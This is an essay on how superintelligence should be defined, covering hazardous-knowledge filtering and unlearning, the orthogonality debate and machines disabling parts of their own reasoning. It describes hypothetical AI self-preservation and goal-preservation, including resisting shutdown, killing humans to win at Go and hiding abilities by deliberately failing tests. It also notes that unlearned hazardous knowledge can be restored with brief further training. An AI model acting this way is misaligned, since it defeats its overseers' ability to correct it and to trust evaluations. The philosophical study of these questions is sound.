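One method is to leave a topic out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They filtered out text that could help someone make biological weapons and compared the results with a model trained on unfiltered data. The filtered models knew much less about the topic, and the researchers observed no loss in unrelated abilities. The filtered models were also substantially resistant to relearning the topic through further training on up to 300 million tokens (word fragments) of text about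 biological threats.

The filtered models could still use the missing information when given it, for example through a search tool, because they kept the ability to read about biology and reason from what they read. An agent with internet access could therefore recover much of what the filtering removed.

The other method, *unlearning*, alters a model after training. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) wrote 3,668 multiple-choice questions on knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber attacks. They then adjusted a model so that its internal activity became disordered when it processed hazardous text but stayed close to normal for ordinary text. In a model with 7 billion parameters, accuracy on the biology questions fell from about 64 to 31 percent (guessing would give 25). Accuracy on a broad test of academic subjects fell only from about 58 to 57 percent. The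 losses were larger in neighbouring subjects such as virology and computer security, so the method did not completely separate hazardous knowledge from related knowledge.

Unlearning often suppresses knowledge without erasing it. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024), Łucki and colleagues took a model altered by this method and recovered most of its hazardous abilities by training it further on as few as ten unrelated examples. The broad test score had stayed high partly because the intervention changed so little. Filtering is more convincing evidence that abilities can exist separately, because the filtered models never learned the material.

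These experiments remove knowledge of a topic, which is comparatively easy to isolate. Most text about dangerous viruses, for example, contains recognisable words, and few other subjects depend on it. A kind of reasoning is much harder to remove. To produce a model that could not work out other people's motives, a developer would have to filter out novels, court reports, history, business correspondence and many jokes, and the remaining text might not be enough to teach the model to write a sensible letter.

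Experiments with computer code in training data suggest that reasoning ability carries over between subjects. *To Code, or Not To Code?* (Aryabumi et al., 2024) compared models trained with and without code. Adding code improved programming, but it also improved reasoning in ordinary language by up to 8.2 percent compared with training on text alone. A developer who left out code to prevent a model from programming would also make it somewhat worse at reasoning about other things. The effect was modest, so the abilities are linked but separable.

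Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, come closer to separating kinds of processing. They removed the components of a model's weights that it mostly uses to reproduce memorised text. The model became worse at recalling facts and at arithmetic, but it largely kept its ability to reason logically and to answer questions about a passage it was given. Arithmetic in these models therefore seems to rely partly on the same components as memory, although few people would have grouped it with reciting facts rather than with logic. The human classification that Hendrycks and colleagues use may therefore separate abilities that are not separate in a machine.

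All of these models were small by the standards of 2026. A larger model might have more separate machinery for each skill, or it might rely more on general methods that serve many skills. The experiments also do not test whether a model could lose strategic or moral reasoning and still do first-rate science, a question that matters to the dispute about whether intelligence includes the ability to question one's goals.

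### How separable abilities affect the definitions

AI abilities seem to improve together, but they can reach the human level at different times. Under current methods, a model that is better than others at one kind of task is usually better at many kinds, so an extremely narrow superintelligence is an unlikely by-product of general training. But AlphaFold and the chess programs show that people can build a narrow superintelligence on purpose, at least for well-defined tasks. Even a model with general training can be far better than most experts at calculation but still worse than the best researchers at choosing what to calculate.

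The broad and narrow definitions are therefore likely to classify real systems differently for some period. A model could exceed every human at mathematics and at finding software flaws, and have a good general education, but still have gaps that disqualify it under the breadth condition. The evidence does not establish how long that period will last. Some weaknesses have disappeared within one generation of models or after a change in the surrounding software, while others remained from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

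The removal experiments also suggest that developers could deliberately prolong this unevenness. If a company can keep knowledge of virology out of a capable model, it can build a system that is superhuman in most domains and incompetent in one that the company chooses. A safety measure might keep such a system from meeting a strict definition of superintelligence, although access to a textbook could be enough for it to qualify.

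## Whether a superintelligence must be able to question its own goals

Ethical reasoning is a domain people care about, so a machine that met the breadth condition would presumably be far better at it than any human. It should easily see that turning the whole Earth into paperclips would be terrible. Yet a superintelligence does just that in Bostrom's best-known scenario, because its only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Some critics say a machine so foolish about its goals would not be superintelligent. Defenders of the scenario reply that it might understand ethics perfectly well without being motivated by it.

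### Two senses of "intelligence" in one argument

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, develop the criticism in detail. They reconstruct the standard argument that AI could cause human extinction as follows:

1. People may well build superintelligent AI, and they would be unable to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Superintelligent AI is therefore an existential risk.

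Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The first premise uses Bostrom's 2014 definition of superintelligence, which is roughly human intelligence and much more of it. Müller and Cannon call this *general intelligence*. The second premise is the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom set out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). There he took intelligence to be roughly "the capacity for instrumental reasoning", or skill at finding effective means to whatever goal an agent has.

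Müller and Cannon connect this *instrumental intelligence* with decision theory. In that theory, a rational agent multiplies the value of each possible outcome of an action by its probability, adds up the results, and picks the action with the highest total. The theory takes the values as given. An agent can become much better at estimating probabilities and thinking of actions without changing what it values.

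An argument is invalid if it depends on a word whose meaning changes between premises. For example, rivers have banks, and banks lend money, but rivers do not lend money. The problem remains even if general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence, because the orthogonality thesis would then hold for only part of the machine's mind, and the rest might still affect which goals it pursues.

Müller and Cannon think that using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout doesn't repair the argument, because it makes one of the premises false. If both premises refer to general intelligence, the second is doubtful, because people have general intelligence and can reject a goal after thinking about it. If both refer to instrumental intelligence, the first is doubtful, because AlphaGo already has superhuman instrumental intelligence at Go and nobody worries about losing control of it. Müller and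 Cannon still think instrumental AI could do enormous damage if people designed or used it badly.

### Looking beyond the task

To show that instrumental intelligence is not enough, Müller and Cannon discuss a chess computer, imagined by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, whose goal is to play chess as well as possible. It works out that it needs more computing power and a secure supply of electricity, and might conclude that killing all humans is the safest way to achieve its goal. A real chess program has no information about electricity or humans. Omohundro's machine becomes dangerous only when it goes outside the *frame* of the game, the set of things it treats as relevant.

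Müller and Cannon compare the two kinds of intelligence to a foot soldier and a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out his orders and stay alive, and his problem remains much the same throughout the battle. The general has to keep deciding what the problem is. She may realise, for example, that she should withdraw and lose a battle to win the war. Müller and Cannon argue that a machine needs this wider kind of intelligence to threaten humanity, and that a machine that had it could also reflect on its goals.

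Their main example is AlphaGo+++, an imaginary, vastly improved version of AlphaGo. They list four thoughts that it could supposedly have, and ten that it could not, under the standard account of existential risk. The table paraphrases some of them.

| Open to AlphaGo+++ | Closed to AlphaGo+++ |
|---|---|
| I could win by bribing my opponent, so I will rob a bank | It is more honourable to win by playing better |
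| I cannot win if someone turns me off | I am responsible for what I do |
| World domination would improve my chances | World domination might cause suffering and violate rights |
| Killing all humans would improve my chances | Some things matter more than my winning at Go |

Müller and Cannon see no good reason why a machine that can work out everything in the left column should be unable to work out what is in the right column. They call the line between the columns arbitrary.

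The example of the general does not show this. She gives up a battle because she wants to win the war, so she is choosing a better means to a goal she never questions. She would be questioning it if she asked whether her country should be fighting at all. Considering more of the world is different from reconsidering one's final goal, and Omohundro's machine needs only the first ability. A system could have broad knowledge and still use all of it to win at Go.

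Müller and Cannon are right that Bostrom uses two notions of intelligence, but they have not shown that the argument for existential risk needs both. Broad instrumental intelligence might be enough for the argument's first premise. The Legg-Hutter score, their example of instrumental intelligence, rewards success across a very wide range of environments.

### Four ways to keep a bad goal

Müller and Cannon also ask what would stop a generally intelligent machine from rejecting a bad goal, and consider four possible answers. Häggström (2021) replies to each in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*.

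| Possible answer | Häggström's reply |
|---|---|
| It could not reflect on its goals | False by the definition of superintelligence |
| It could reflect on them but would not | Uncertain, and may depend on its design |
| It would reflect but never revise them | True apart from rare special cases |
| It would revise them but not act on the change | False, because an AI's goal is whatever it acts to achieve |

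Müller and Cannon reject all four because humans sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly. This shows that a general intelligence can do these things, but the orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible. It could be true even if most intelligent agents revised their goals, as long as some didn't have to.

Häggström agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its goals, since humans can. He also expects it to spend a lot of time thinking about its *instrumental goals*, the ones it pursues as steps towards something else. He is less sure how often it would examine its final goal. Humans seem to do this more than other animals, but he considers it a wild extrapolation to infer that a superintelligence would do it even more.

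His central argument is that a machine would judge any change to its goal by the goal it already has. Suppose the paperclip machine considers preserving ecosystems instead. It needs a standard for comparing the two goals, and its goal is still to maximise paperclips, so it picks whichever goal will lead to more paperclips. That is nearly always the old goal, so the machine keeps it.

Häggström imagines one exception, in which a more powerful AI threatens to destroy the machine and every paperclip it can find unless the machine adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal. The AI also promises to maintain a mountain-sized heap of 10^17 paperclips if the machine complies. The machine rewrites its goal because doing so will lead to more paperclips, not because it has concluded that ecosystems matter more.

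The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine could not rise above its narrow view and recognise a more worthwhile goal. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never have had the goal of maximising paperclips. Its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. This answer makes the thought experiment consistent, but it does not show that anyone could build a highly intelligent machine with such a fixed goal. Häggström later conceded that his answer is somewhat circular for this reason.

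### The argument from goal preservation

Häggström's argument rests on the idea that an agent has a reason to keep its current final goal, because the agent is more likely to achieve that goal if it still has it later. Bostrom calls this *goal-content integrity* and expects almost any sufficiently intelligent agent to value it. He allows for several exceptions. An agent might adopt keeping promises as a final goal so that others will trust it, or change its goals because others care what they are. It might already have a goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate. Or it might delete part of a complicated goal if that part takes up too much storage and will probably never matter.

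In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. In one of their examples, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose this goal overnight and never finish. If she paints all day without pressing the button, she is working towards her goal on the first day and no longer has it on the second. She therefore never fails to take the means to a goal she has at that time.

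A critic in a LessWrong discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* replies that Marian is irrational at the moment when she decides not to press the button. She still wants a blue wall then, and she knows that her decision will prevent it. Two ways of scoring the future, which another participant wrote down, help to explain the disagreement:

- Score by present values: Σ V₀(sₜ)
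- Score by the values held at each time: Σ Vₜ(sₜ)

Here sₜ is the state of the world on day t, V₀ measures how good that state is by the agent's present values, Vₜ measures it by the values the agent will have on that day, and Σ adds up the daily scores. When the future is uncertain, the agent uses the expected total.

Suppose a machine can either make 10 paperclips a day for ten days, or make 10 paperclips on the first day and then switch to valuing and baking cakes, at 10 a day for the other nine. Keeping its goal scores 100 by its present values, and switching scores 10. Both options score 100 if each day's output is judged by the values the machine has that day. An agent that maximised the total scored this second way would want to change its goal immediately to something very easy to achieve, such as the continued existence of sand.

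Southan and his co-authors claim only that abandoning a goal is not instrumentally irrational, not that agents would follow the second rule. The critic seems right about agents that care now about what happens later, which covers most of the goals people worry about. A machine that wants paperclips to exist next year has a reason today to ensure that something will still be making them. Whether real machines will have such goals depends on how people build them. Southan also accepts in the discussion that an AI might preserve its goals for reasons other than instrumental rationality.

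Even if the timing problem defeats the argument for goal preservation, a machine that abandons the goal of making paperclips may adopt one that is no better, such as making staples. To conclude that superintelligence brings good goals, critics also need a reason to think that goals would change for the better.

### Knowing what is right and caring about it

Häggström thinks "accessible" is ambiguous in the lists about AlphaGo+++. A thought is *weakly accessible* to a machine if the machine can consider whether the thought is true, and *strongly accessible* if the machine can also conclude that it is true. Every thought in the right column is weakly accessible to a superintelligence, because humans can consider it.

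Strong accessibility is more complicated, because greater intelligence makes false conclusions less accessible. A very intelligent agent will not conclude that the moon is made of green cheese. Häggström applies this to one of Müller and Cannon's closed thoughts, that killing all humans has negative utility, all else being equal. If "utility" means the number of Go games the machine wins, the thought is false. If it means total pleasure minus total suffering in the world, the machine may conclude that the thought is true and still kill everyone, because it cares only about Go.

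He admits that three controversial claims in *metaethics*, the study of what moral judgements are and whether they can be true, would together defeat most of his reply:

- Moral realism holds that there are objective moral truths.
- Moral cognitivism, in the sense he needs, holds that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them. Philosophers more often use the term for the view that moral judgements are beliefs.
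- Moral internalism, again in the form he needs, holds that any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows these truths will act on them.

Dung cites a 2020 survey in which about 65 percent of metaethics specialists accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41 percent accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two answers were unrelated, about 27 percent would favour both. The real figure is probably lower if, as Dung thinks, realists are more likely than others to reject internalism. Many internalists also hold a weaker view than the one Häggström describes. They think a moral judgement motivates only people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, or that other desires can outweigh the motivation it provides. The paperclip machine might not be normal in the relevant sense, or its desire for paperclips might outweigh its moral motivation.

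Häggström is sceptical of the combination but does not rule it out, so he thinks it reduces the risk from superintelligence without eliminating it. He also describes an intermediate possibility, which he credits to Stuart Armstrong, in which reflection leads agents to one of several stable goals, depending on where they start. Intelligence would then exclude some final goals without selecting the morally best one.

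Dung argues that even a strong form of internalism would not make a superintelligence moral. He mainly distinguishes moral understanding from moral motivation. A machine could write excellent ethics papers and give the best available answers about what it ought to do without wanting to do it. The orthogonality thesis is about final goals, so it could hold even if intelligence brings great skill at moral reasoning.

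Philosophers have long discussed *amoralists*, people who understand moral arguments well but feel no pull to act on them. Internalists seem to deny that a machine could be like this, since they hold that sincere moral judgements motivate. Dung replies that internalism is about what counts as a moral judgement. A strict internalist can accept that a professor of ethics might be an amoralist, but would say that when the professor calls lying wrong, it is not a genuine moral judgement. Likewise, if a machine says that killing is wrong and then kills everyone, strict internalism implies only that it did not sincerely judge killing to be wrong, which Dung calls "not comforting."

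This reply works if internalism is a rule about applying the term "moral judgement". It is less effective against philosophers who think that grasping a moral truth is an intellectual achievement and necessarily motivates whoever grasps it. They can say that the machine has failed to understand something, but they still need to show that high intelligence in other domains brings this kind of understanding, which internalism alone does not establish.

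Müller and Cannon consider a similar repair, in which a machine has moral insight but no motivation to act on it. They object that people who rely on this repair must argue that such a machine is possible, and that the repair would make the orthogonality thesis unnecessary. They are right about the first point. But if moral insight need not change a machine's final goals, that is a reason to believe the orthogonality thesis, not a replacement for it.

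Dung also has to explain why humans often change their final goals if a superintelligence would not. He suggests that human final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which people do not revise. This stretches the notion of a final goal, and people on hunger strike can act against the drive to eat even if they cannot get rid of it. He also suggests that processes unrelated to reasoning may fix an AI's goals, even if this is not true of humans, but that depends on how developers train the AI.

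### Learning ethics along with everything else

Moral ability might be hard to separate from intelligence in practice, even if the two are distinct in principle. Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, suggests that people develop both through the same kind of learning. If so, making a machine unresponsive to ethical considerations could seriously damage its ability to solve other problems.

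He draws much of his evidence from child development. Infants have to trust their senses before they can test how reliable those senses are, and they have to trust other people before they can learn whom to trust. To predict what adults will do, they learn to represent goals and beliefs that differ from their own, which is also necessary for recognising harm and unfairness. During their second year, many children will help a stranger complete a task the stranger has failed at, without any reward. At three or four, they may resist a rule from an adult in authority because they consider it harmful or unfair.

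Railton argues that cooperation explains much of human intellectual achievement. A two-year-old is about as good at solving problems alone as a chimpanzee of the same age, but is much better at joining others in a shared task. Language also depends on enough people speaking sincerely and helpfully. He adds that psychopaths tend to have serious problems with attention, impulse control and anticipating bad outcomes, including for themselves, although they are popularly seen as coldly rational.

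People with manipulative personalities are a possible counterexample, because some are intelligent and successful. Railton replies that they exploit communities that more cooperative people have built and maintained. That answer is plausible for humans, but a machine might be able to exploit such communities too. A language model can learn from billions of pages that people wrote for one another, without earning their trust as a child must. A superintelligence made up of many copies could also cooperate very well with itself without cooperating with humans at all.

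Railton does not claim that a superintelligence must be moral, and he stresses that research on how the brain makes ethical judgements is at an early stage. His argument gives reason to think that someone is less likely to build a brilliant machine with no grasp of ethics. It is weaker evidence that the machine's final goals would be good, because understanding people is useful for deceiving them as well as for helping them.

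Dung sets a higher standard for refuting the orthogonality thesis. A critic would have to show that having or learning certain abilities requires certain final goals. He says Railton does not try to show this, but Railton comes closer than Dung allows, because curiosity, trust and willingness to cooperate are partly motives. Still, a machine could have all of these and also have the final goal of making paperclips.

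*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) is closer to Dung's standard. It rejects the orthogonality thesis, arguing that evolved intelligence is "inherently value-laden" because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This is good evidence against the idea that animals first acquire a neutral intelligence and then add goals. But evolution has produced intelligent animals with very different wants, from solitary octopuses to highly social apes, so the fact that intelligence develops together with some values does not imply that it requires moral ones.

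Dung's evidence on the other side comes from reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding certain results. Developers can train a system to pursue nearly any reward they can specify, however pointless. Some game-playing programs have learned to move endlessly in circles because this earns points. Dung leaves open whether training with such simple rewards could produce the full range of a superintelligence's abilities. If it could not, broad ability would place some limits on the goals a system could have.

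Current language models show that moral understanding can come with general training. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) cites evidence that these models consistently show a high degree of moral understanding, which makes them less likely to exploit badly worded instructions. It argues against assuming that a superintelligence would interpret a request as crudely as the paperclip story suggests. It also accepts that a system's goals may change in unfamiliar situations and that bad goals may be hard to detect. A system with such goals could understand exactly what its users meant and still pursue something else.

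### Goals that a machine has to work out

Häggström assumes that the machine's present goal is precise enough for the machine to judge any proposed replacement by it. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, points out that few goals are that precise. Even "maximise paperclips" does not settle whether staples or a clip 20 nanometres long would count, or whether an object is still a paperclip if there is no paper left and nobody to use it. If only useful paperclips count, the machine has a reason to keep some people alive.

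Programmers could not answer all such questions in advance, so the machine would have to learn what its goal is. Petersen argues that this amounts to reasoning about final goals. But learning requires a standard of success. If a machine changes its goal because the old one fell short of some standard, that standard seems to have been its real goal. If it had no such standard, the change was arbitrary. Petersen calls this "Hume's dilemma", after the philosopher David Hume.

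His solution is to use *coherence* as the standard. The machine looks for the interpretation of its goal that best fits its other goals and its beliefs about the world. Coherence can favour one interpretation over another without itself being a specific goal such as making paperclips. People seem to do something similar when they want a good life and gradually work out what that involves.

Petersen then takes several steps from coherence to ethics:

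1. A coherent agent plans on behalf of its future selves and makes its goals consistent with theirs.
2. Software can copy and modify itself, so there is no sharp line between its future selves and other agents that continue its work.
3. The same connection runs backwards to the people who designed it, whose intentions help to determine what its goal is.
4. Those people's goals are connected with other people's, so the machine ends up looking for coherence among everyone's goals, which is close to ethical reasoning.

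The argument is weakest when it extends from the machine's successors to its designers. A machine needs its successors' cooperation to complete its plans, but its designers have already done their part. Their intentions matter to the machine only if it wants to follow them. It could also interpret a vague goal in whatever way is easiest to achieve. And coherence does not guarantee kindness, as Petersen acknowledges by citing the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants to maximise suffering.

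Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be highly ethical at about 30 percent. He concedes that his argument may not apply to a machine with a simple goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible of an exactly specified alloy, shape and size. His earlier steps are more convincing. A machine with a goal like "help people" has to ask what the goal means, and it cannot find the answer just by consulting the goal. For such machines, the distinction between finding means and questioning ends is much less clear than Bostrom's definition of intelligence suggests.

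### What the breadth condition requires

Häggström and Dung defend the orthogonality thesis, but both expect a superintelligence to be able to question its goals. This ability follows almost automatically from the breadth condition if ethical reasoning is a domain and superintelligence is defined by capacity. The condition does not imply that the machine will use the ability often, or that it will replace a bad goal with a good one. Those claims depend on the metaethical views that Häggström lists, or on evidence about machine learning that nobody has yet.

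A definition in terms of performance is harder to apply. Examiners could ask a machine to assess other people's goals, then compare its answers with those of human experts. A machine whose final goal is to make paperclips might do extremely well on this test. If examiners also scored its choice of final goal, they would have to decide which goals are good, and the definition would include a moral standard as well as a cognitive one.

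If internalists are right that a machine without moral motivation cannot make genuine moral judgements, such a machine may not surpass humans at making them. Under Good's definition, that could disqualify it as a superintelligence. Under Bostrom's "virtually all" standard, the answer would depend on whether the gap counted as one missing domain or as a weakness in every field where ethical questions arise.

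Bostrom anticipated part of this problem in 2012. The philosopher Derek Parfit had imagined a man who cares about pain in the ordinary way, except that he never minds the prospect of pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over mild discomfort on Wednesday. Parfit considered this preference irrational. Bostrom took no position on that, but said the man could still be excellent at planning. Similarly, he argued, an agent could be perfect at instrumental reasoning "even whilst lacking some other faculty constitutive of rationality proper", or a faculty it would need to grasp moral truths fully.

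This concession lets the orthogonality thesis hold even if objective moral truths exist and motivate everyone who fully understands them, but it does so by allowing a very intelligent agent to lack something that humans may have. Bostrom could accept this in 2012 because he was using "intelligence" in the instrumental sense. It fits less well with his 1998 definition of superintelligence, which included general wisdom.

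*Architectural Wisdom* (2026) explicitly separates intelligence, which it describes as accepting a goal and optimising within it, from wisdom, which judges whether the goal is worth pursuing. On this view, questioning goals is not part of intelligence, so a superintelligence need not be able to do it. The paper concedes that wisdom is harder to measure than intelligence and lacks comparable benchmarks. That is a practical reason to leave wisdom out of a test, but there is no obvious reason to exclude it when asking whether a machine surpasses people at everything they do with their minds.

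If a broadly capable machine could not question its own goals, that would probably not be an accident. A machine that can explain why a person should not devote a whole life to paperclips has most of what it needs to ask the same question about itself. It would be unable to do so only if its designers, or the machine itself, had blocked that use of its reasoning.

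## Whether a system that disables part of its reasoning still qualifies

A superintelligence that could question its goals might decide to give up that ability. It might also disable other parts of its reasoning, such as the part that weighs threats, or its designers might have deliberately left an ability out. Such a system could still outdo every human at physics and engineering. Whether it counts as superintelligent depends partly on whether it actually lacks the ability.

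### Why a machine might disable its own reasoning

A system might disable part of its reasoning to protect its goals. Bostrom argues that an agent has a reason to prevent changes to its final goals, so an agent that expected thinking about its goals to change them would have a reason to stop.

This motive depends on what the machine expects reflection to do. Häggström's paperclip machine judges every alternative goal by how many paperclips it would produce, so it has little reason to disable reflection. A machine would do so only if it thought Müller and Cannon were at least partly right that reflection can change goals. It would also have to act before its own goal changed. If that goal were vague, like helping people in Petersen's argument, the machine would no longer be able to work out what the goal requires.

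Another motive is to become immune to threats. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980, first published 1960) treats rationality as a collection of attributes, such as calculating correctly, having consistent values and being able to receive messages, rather than a single scale from rational to irrational. A person can lack one of these attributes and keep the rest. Any of them can be a handicap when facing a threat, because threats work only on people who can understand them and comply. It may therefore be rational to want "the power to suspend certain rational capabilities in particular situations".

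Some of Schelling's examples involve no loss of intelligence. A secret ballot prevents voters from proving how they voted, so nobody gains by threatening them. A rich man could protect himself from extortion by having his assets legally impounded, or by breaking the hand he uses to sign cheques. He could also drug his brain, which would impair his reasoning.

Parfit (1984) turns that last suggestion into a story. An armed robber orders a man to open the safe where he keeps his gold. If the man doesn't do so within five minutes, the robber will start shooting his children one by one. The police are at least fifteen minutes away. The man thinks the robber will probably kill the whole family even if he gets the gold, because they could describe the robber's car to the police. So the man takes a drug that makes him very irrational for a short time. He begs the robber to kill the children he loves,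 and when the robber tortures him, he begs him to continue. Threats no longer work, and the robber can only flee. Parfit argues that on any plausible theory it was rational to take the drug, although the man's behaviour afterwards is irrational.

An agent might also give up an ability because keeping it uses resources. Bostrom points out that intelligence takes time, effort and storage, and that an agent with reliable expert advice may need little intelligence of its own. His example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, then attaches itself permanently and digests part of its brain. This motive seems weak for a machine with very ambitious goals. Bostrom expects an agent to place a very high value on improving its mind if it could become the first superintelligence and so shape the future.

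A machine could often get the same benefits without losing any reasoning. Schelling describes a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but makes a binding bet under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At a price of $17,000, the house would cost him $22,000, so he has to refuse. The seller gives in, and the buyer's ability to reason is unchanged.

*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes a similar option, in which an AI protects itself from blackmail by adopting a strong aversion to giving in, while still understanding every threat. Other agents would have to be able to observe the change, since a blackmailer who did not know about it would make the threat anyway. A machine that wanted to protect its goals from reflection might likewise lock the goals and leave its ability to reflect intact, so that it could reach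 any conclusion about paperclips and still go on making them.

Removing an ability has one advantage over adding an aversion, since it leaves the machine's final goal unchanged. Still, given these alternatives, a machine clever enough to disable its own reasoning would probably often find a solution with fewer drawbacks.

### Limits that designers impose

Designers may leave a gap in an AI's reasoning on purpose. Yudkowsky's best-known proposal of this kind is the "behaviorist genie", an AI that carries out limited tasks for its users and cannot model minds in more detail than an approved set of simple models allows. According to Arbital's *Behaviorist genie*, an entry on a reference site about AI alignment, the restriction should keep the AI from manipulating its programmers and from reasoning about distant superintelligences. It should also prevent simulations of people so detailed that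 the simulated people might be conscious and suffer.

Such an AI could still be extremely good with material objects. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* suggests that it might be able to invent and deploy nanotechnology. In Bostrom's terms it could be an engineering superintelligence, but it would lack the social skills he included in his 1998 definition.

One commenter on the entry doubts that developers would accept such a large loss of effectiveness for the sake of safety. The commenter also suspects that an AI that becomes dangerous as soon as it starts thinking about people has a deep flaw that will cause trouble anyway. Both are objections to building the genie and don't settle how to classify it.

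Whether the system qualifies depends on its design. In one version, the AI detects when a problem is becoming one about minds and diverts it to the approved models. In another, the designers carefully limit the AI's abilities so that it never becomes good at modelling people. Both versions would behave in much the same way, but only the first could plausibly have an ability to understand people that it isn't permitted to use.

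### What it means to have an ability

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) use the distinction between *competence*, which is having an ability, and *performance*, which is successfully showing it. They imagine a man called Kevin who can tell Ming vases from forgeries. He may fail when he is distracted or the room is dark, but he still has the ability. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) applies the same distinction to testing AI systems in general.

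Roughly, Harding and Sharadin hold that a model has an ability if, under some set of conditions, it reliably succeeds when it tries. A model tries to add two numbers if adding best explains its output, even if the model has no intentions. To test this, an examiner can change one of the numbers, which should change the answer, and then reword the question, which should not. If a user tells a model to output 57 whatever comes next and then asks for 23 + 34, the model gives the right answer without trying to add.

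This account makes sense of models that refuse harmful requests. Training on human ratings of their answers makes models produce hate speech far less often, but cleverly worded prompts or a little further training can restore the behavior. Harding and Sharadin conclude that such training mostly changes how often a model tries, with little effect on whether it would succeed. Similarly, they hold that a model behind a perfect filter, which blocks every harmful output, keeps its general ability to produce such output but lacks that ability in the filtered setting.

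Their account has trouble with a model that would never try, whatever anyone did to it. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, yet people would want to say that training had removed the ability. Harding and Sharadin mention a fix from the philosophy of human action, which says that a system has an ability only if it can practically do something that it would normally succeed at if it tried. For a language model, they suggest measuring how practically available an action is by how likely the model is to perform it.

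Under this repair, a machine that has disabled its ability to weigh threats still has that ability if it is reasonably likely to do whatever would restore it. If it would never do so, it has lost the ability for practical purposes, even if all the machinery is intact.

*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes a more generous definition of ability, under which a model can add if it contains any circuit that can perform addition, even if that circuit is never active. A disabled ability would therefore still count unless the circuit was deleted.

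### Four cases

A machine can lack the use of an ability in at least four ways. It may keep the ability but never use it, suspend it so that someone can restore it later, delete it permanently, or delete it and rely on a tool or a copy of itself when needed.

The familiar definitions of superintelligence do not explicitly cover these cases, so the verdicts in the table are inferences. The columns show three ways to read a definition: by what the system does, what it would do if it tried, and what it could regain.

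| Case | What it does | What it would do if it tried | What it could regain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept but unused | Lacks the ability | Has it | Has it |
| Suspended and restorable | Lacks it for now | Has it if the system itself is likely to lift the suspension; otherwise doubtful | Has it |
| Deleted for good | Lacks it | Lacks it | Lacks it |
| Deleted but replaceable | Lacks it until it uses the replacement | Lacks it alone; has it together with the replacement | Has it |

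Bostrom's 2014 definition refers to performance. Taken literally, it would exclude a machine that kept its ability in some subject but did not use it. That is hard to accept, since a chess champion does not become a bad player by retiring. But examiners can observe only performance, and a machine may refuse to cooperate.

Repeated tests can help show whether a system has lost an ability or only become unreliable. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes the two with a constructed example, in which a model gets four attempts at each of ten tasks and at first solves nine of them every time. If it later solves six every time and the other four never, it has lost three tasks. If it still solves each of the nine on some attempts but not all, it can do everything it could before, but less reliably. Occasional success therefore shows that a system has kept an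 ability, while constant failure is weaker evidence that it has lost one, because a system can hide an ability by deliberately failing every time.

The drug in Parfit's story soon wears off, and few people would say that the man who takes it has stopped being a rational person in any lasting sense. But while the drug is working, he cannot decide to think clearly, which is why it protects him.

Suspending an ability would protect a machine much less if the machine could restore it at will. A blackmailer could wait for the ability to return, and an idle question might restart the reflection that the suspension was meant to prevent. Locking the ability away more securely protects the machine better, but it also weakens the case that the machine still has the ability.

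A machine that is superb at AI research could probably rebuild any reasoning ability it had deleted, unless it had also lost the skill or motivation to do so. Testing the replacement might be hard without the original ability, but permanent loss may still be rare in very capable systems.

This is also a problem for the reading based on what a system could regain. Without a limit on time or resources, a machine that could do AI research would count as superintelligent in domains where it had never been competent. Harding and Sharadin suggest a possible limit. If a model can learn to do something with very little computation compared with its original training, this is indirect evidence that it already had the ability. By that standard, the unlearning experiment in which ten unrelated examples restored most of a model's hazardous knowledge looks more like suspension than deletion, whereas a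 machine has lost an ability if restoring it takes a whole new training run.

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong imagines a human-level AI with some goal connected to an Oracle, a superintelligent AI that only answers questions. The human-level AI asks what each possible action would lead to and chooses the one that best serves its goal. Armstrong counts the combination as a superintelligent AI with that goal. By the same reasoning, a machine that deletes an ability and consults a tool instead may be as capable as it was before.

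How closely the tool has to be connected is partly a matter of convention. Harding and Sharadin suggest that whatever stays the same in every test of a model counts as part of it. A tool that is always attached would then be part of the system, but one that the system has to find would not.

Replacing a deleted ability with outside help may defeat the purpose of deleting it. If a machine has deleted its ability to respond to threats but consults a copy that still has it, a blackmailer can try to influence the copy. If a machine has given up questioning its goals, a tool that assesses goals could produce the argument the machine wanted to avoid. Replacement makes most sense when the machine deleted the ability only to free up storage, like Bostrom's agent with good expert advice.

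### How much one lost ability counts

Even a machine that has definitely lost an ability may meet the breadth condition, since most versions allow some exceptions.

A machine might score 130 in each of five domains where human experts score 100. If its score in one domain drops to zero, its average falls to 104, and it exceeds the experts in 80 percent of domains. If the list has fifty domains and the machine loses one, its average is 127.4, and it exceeds them in 98 percent. If "virtually all" means at least 95 percent, a machine that has lost one domain can qualify only if the list has at least twenty. Under the geometric mean, one zero makes the result zero, however long the list is.

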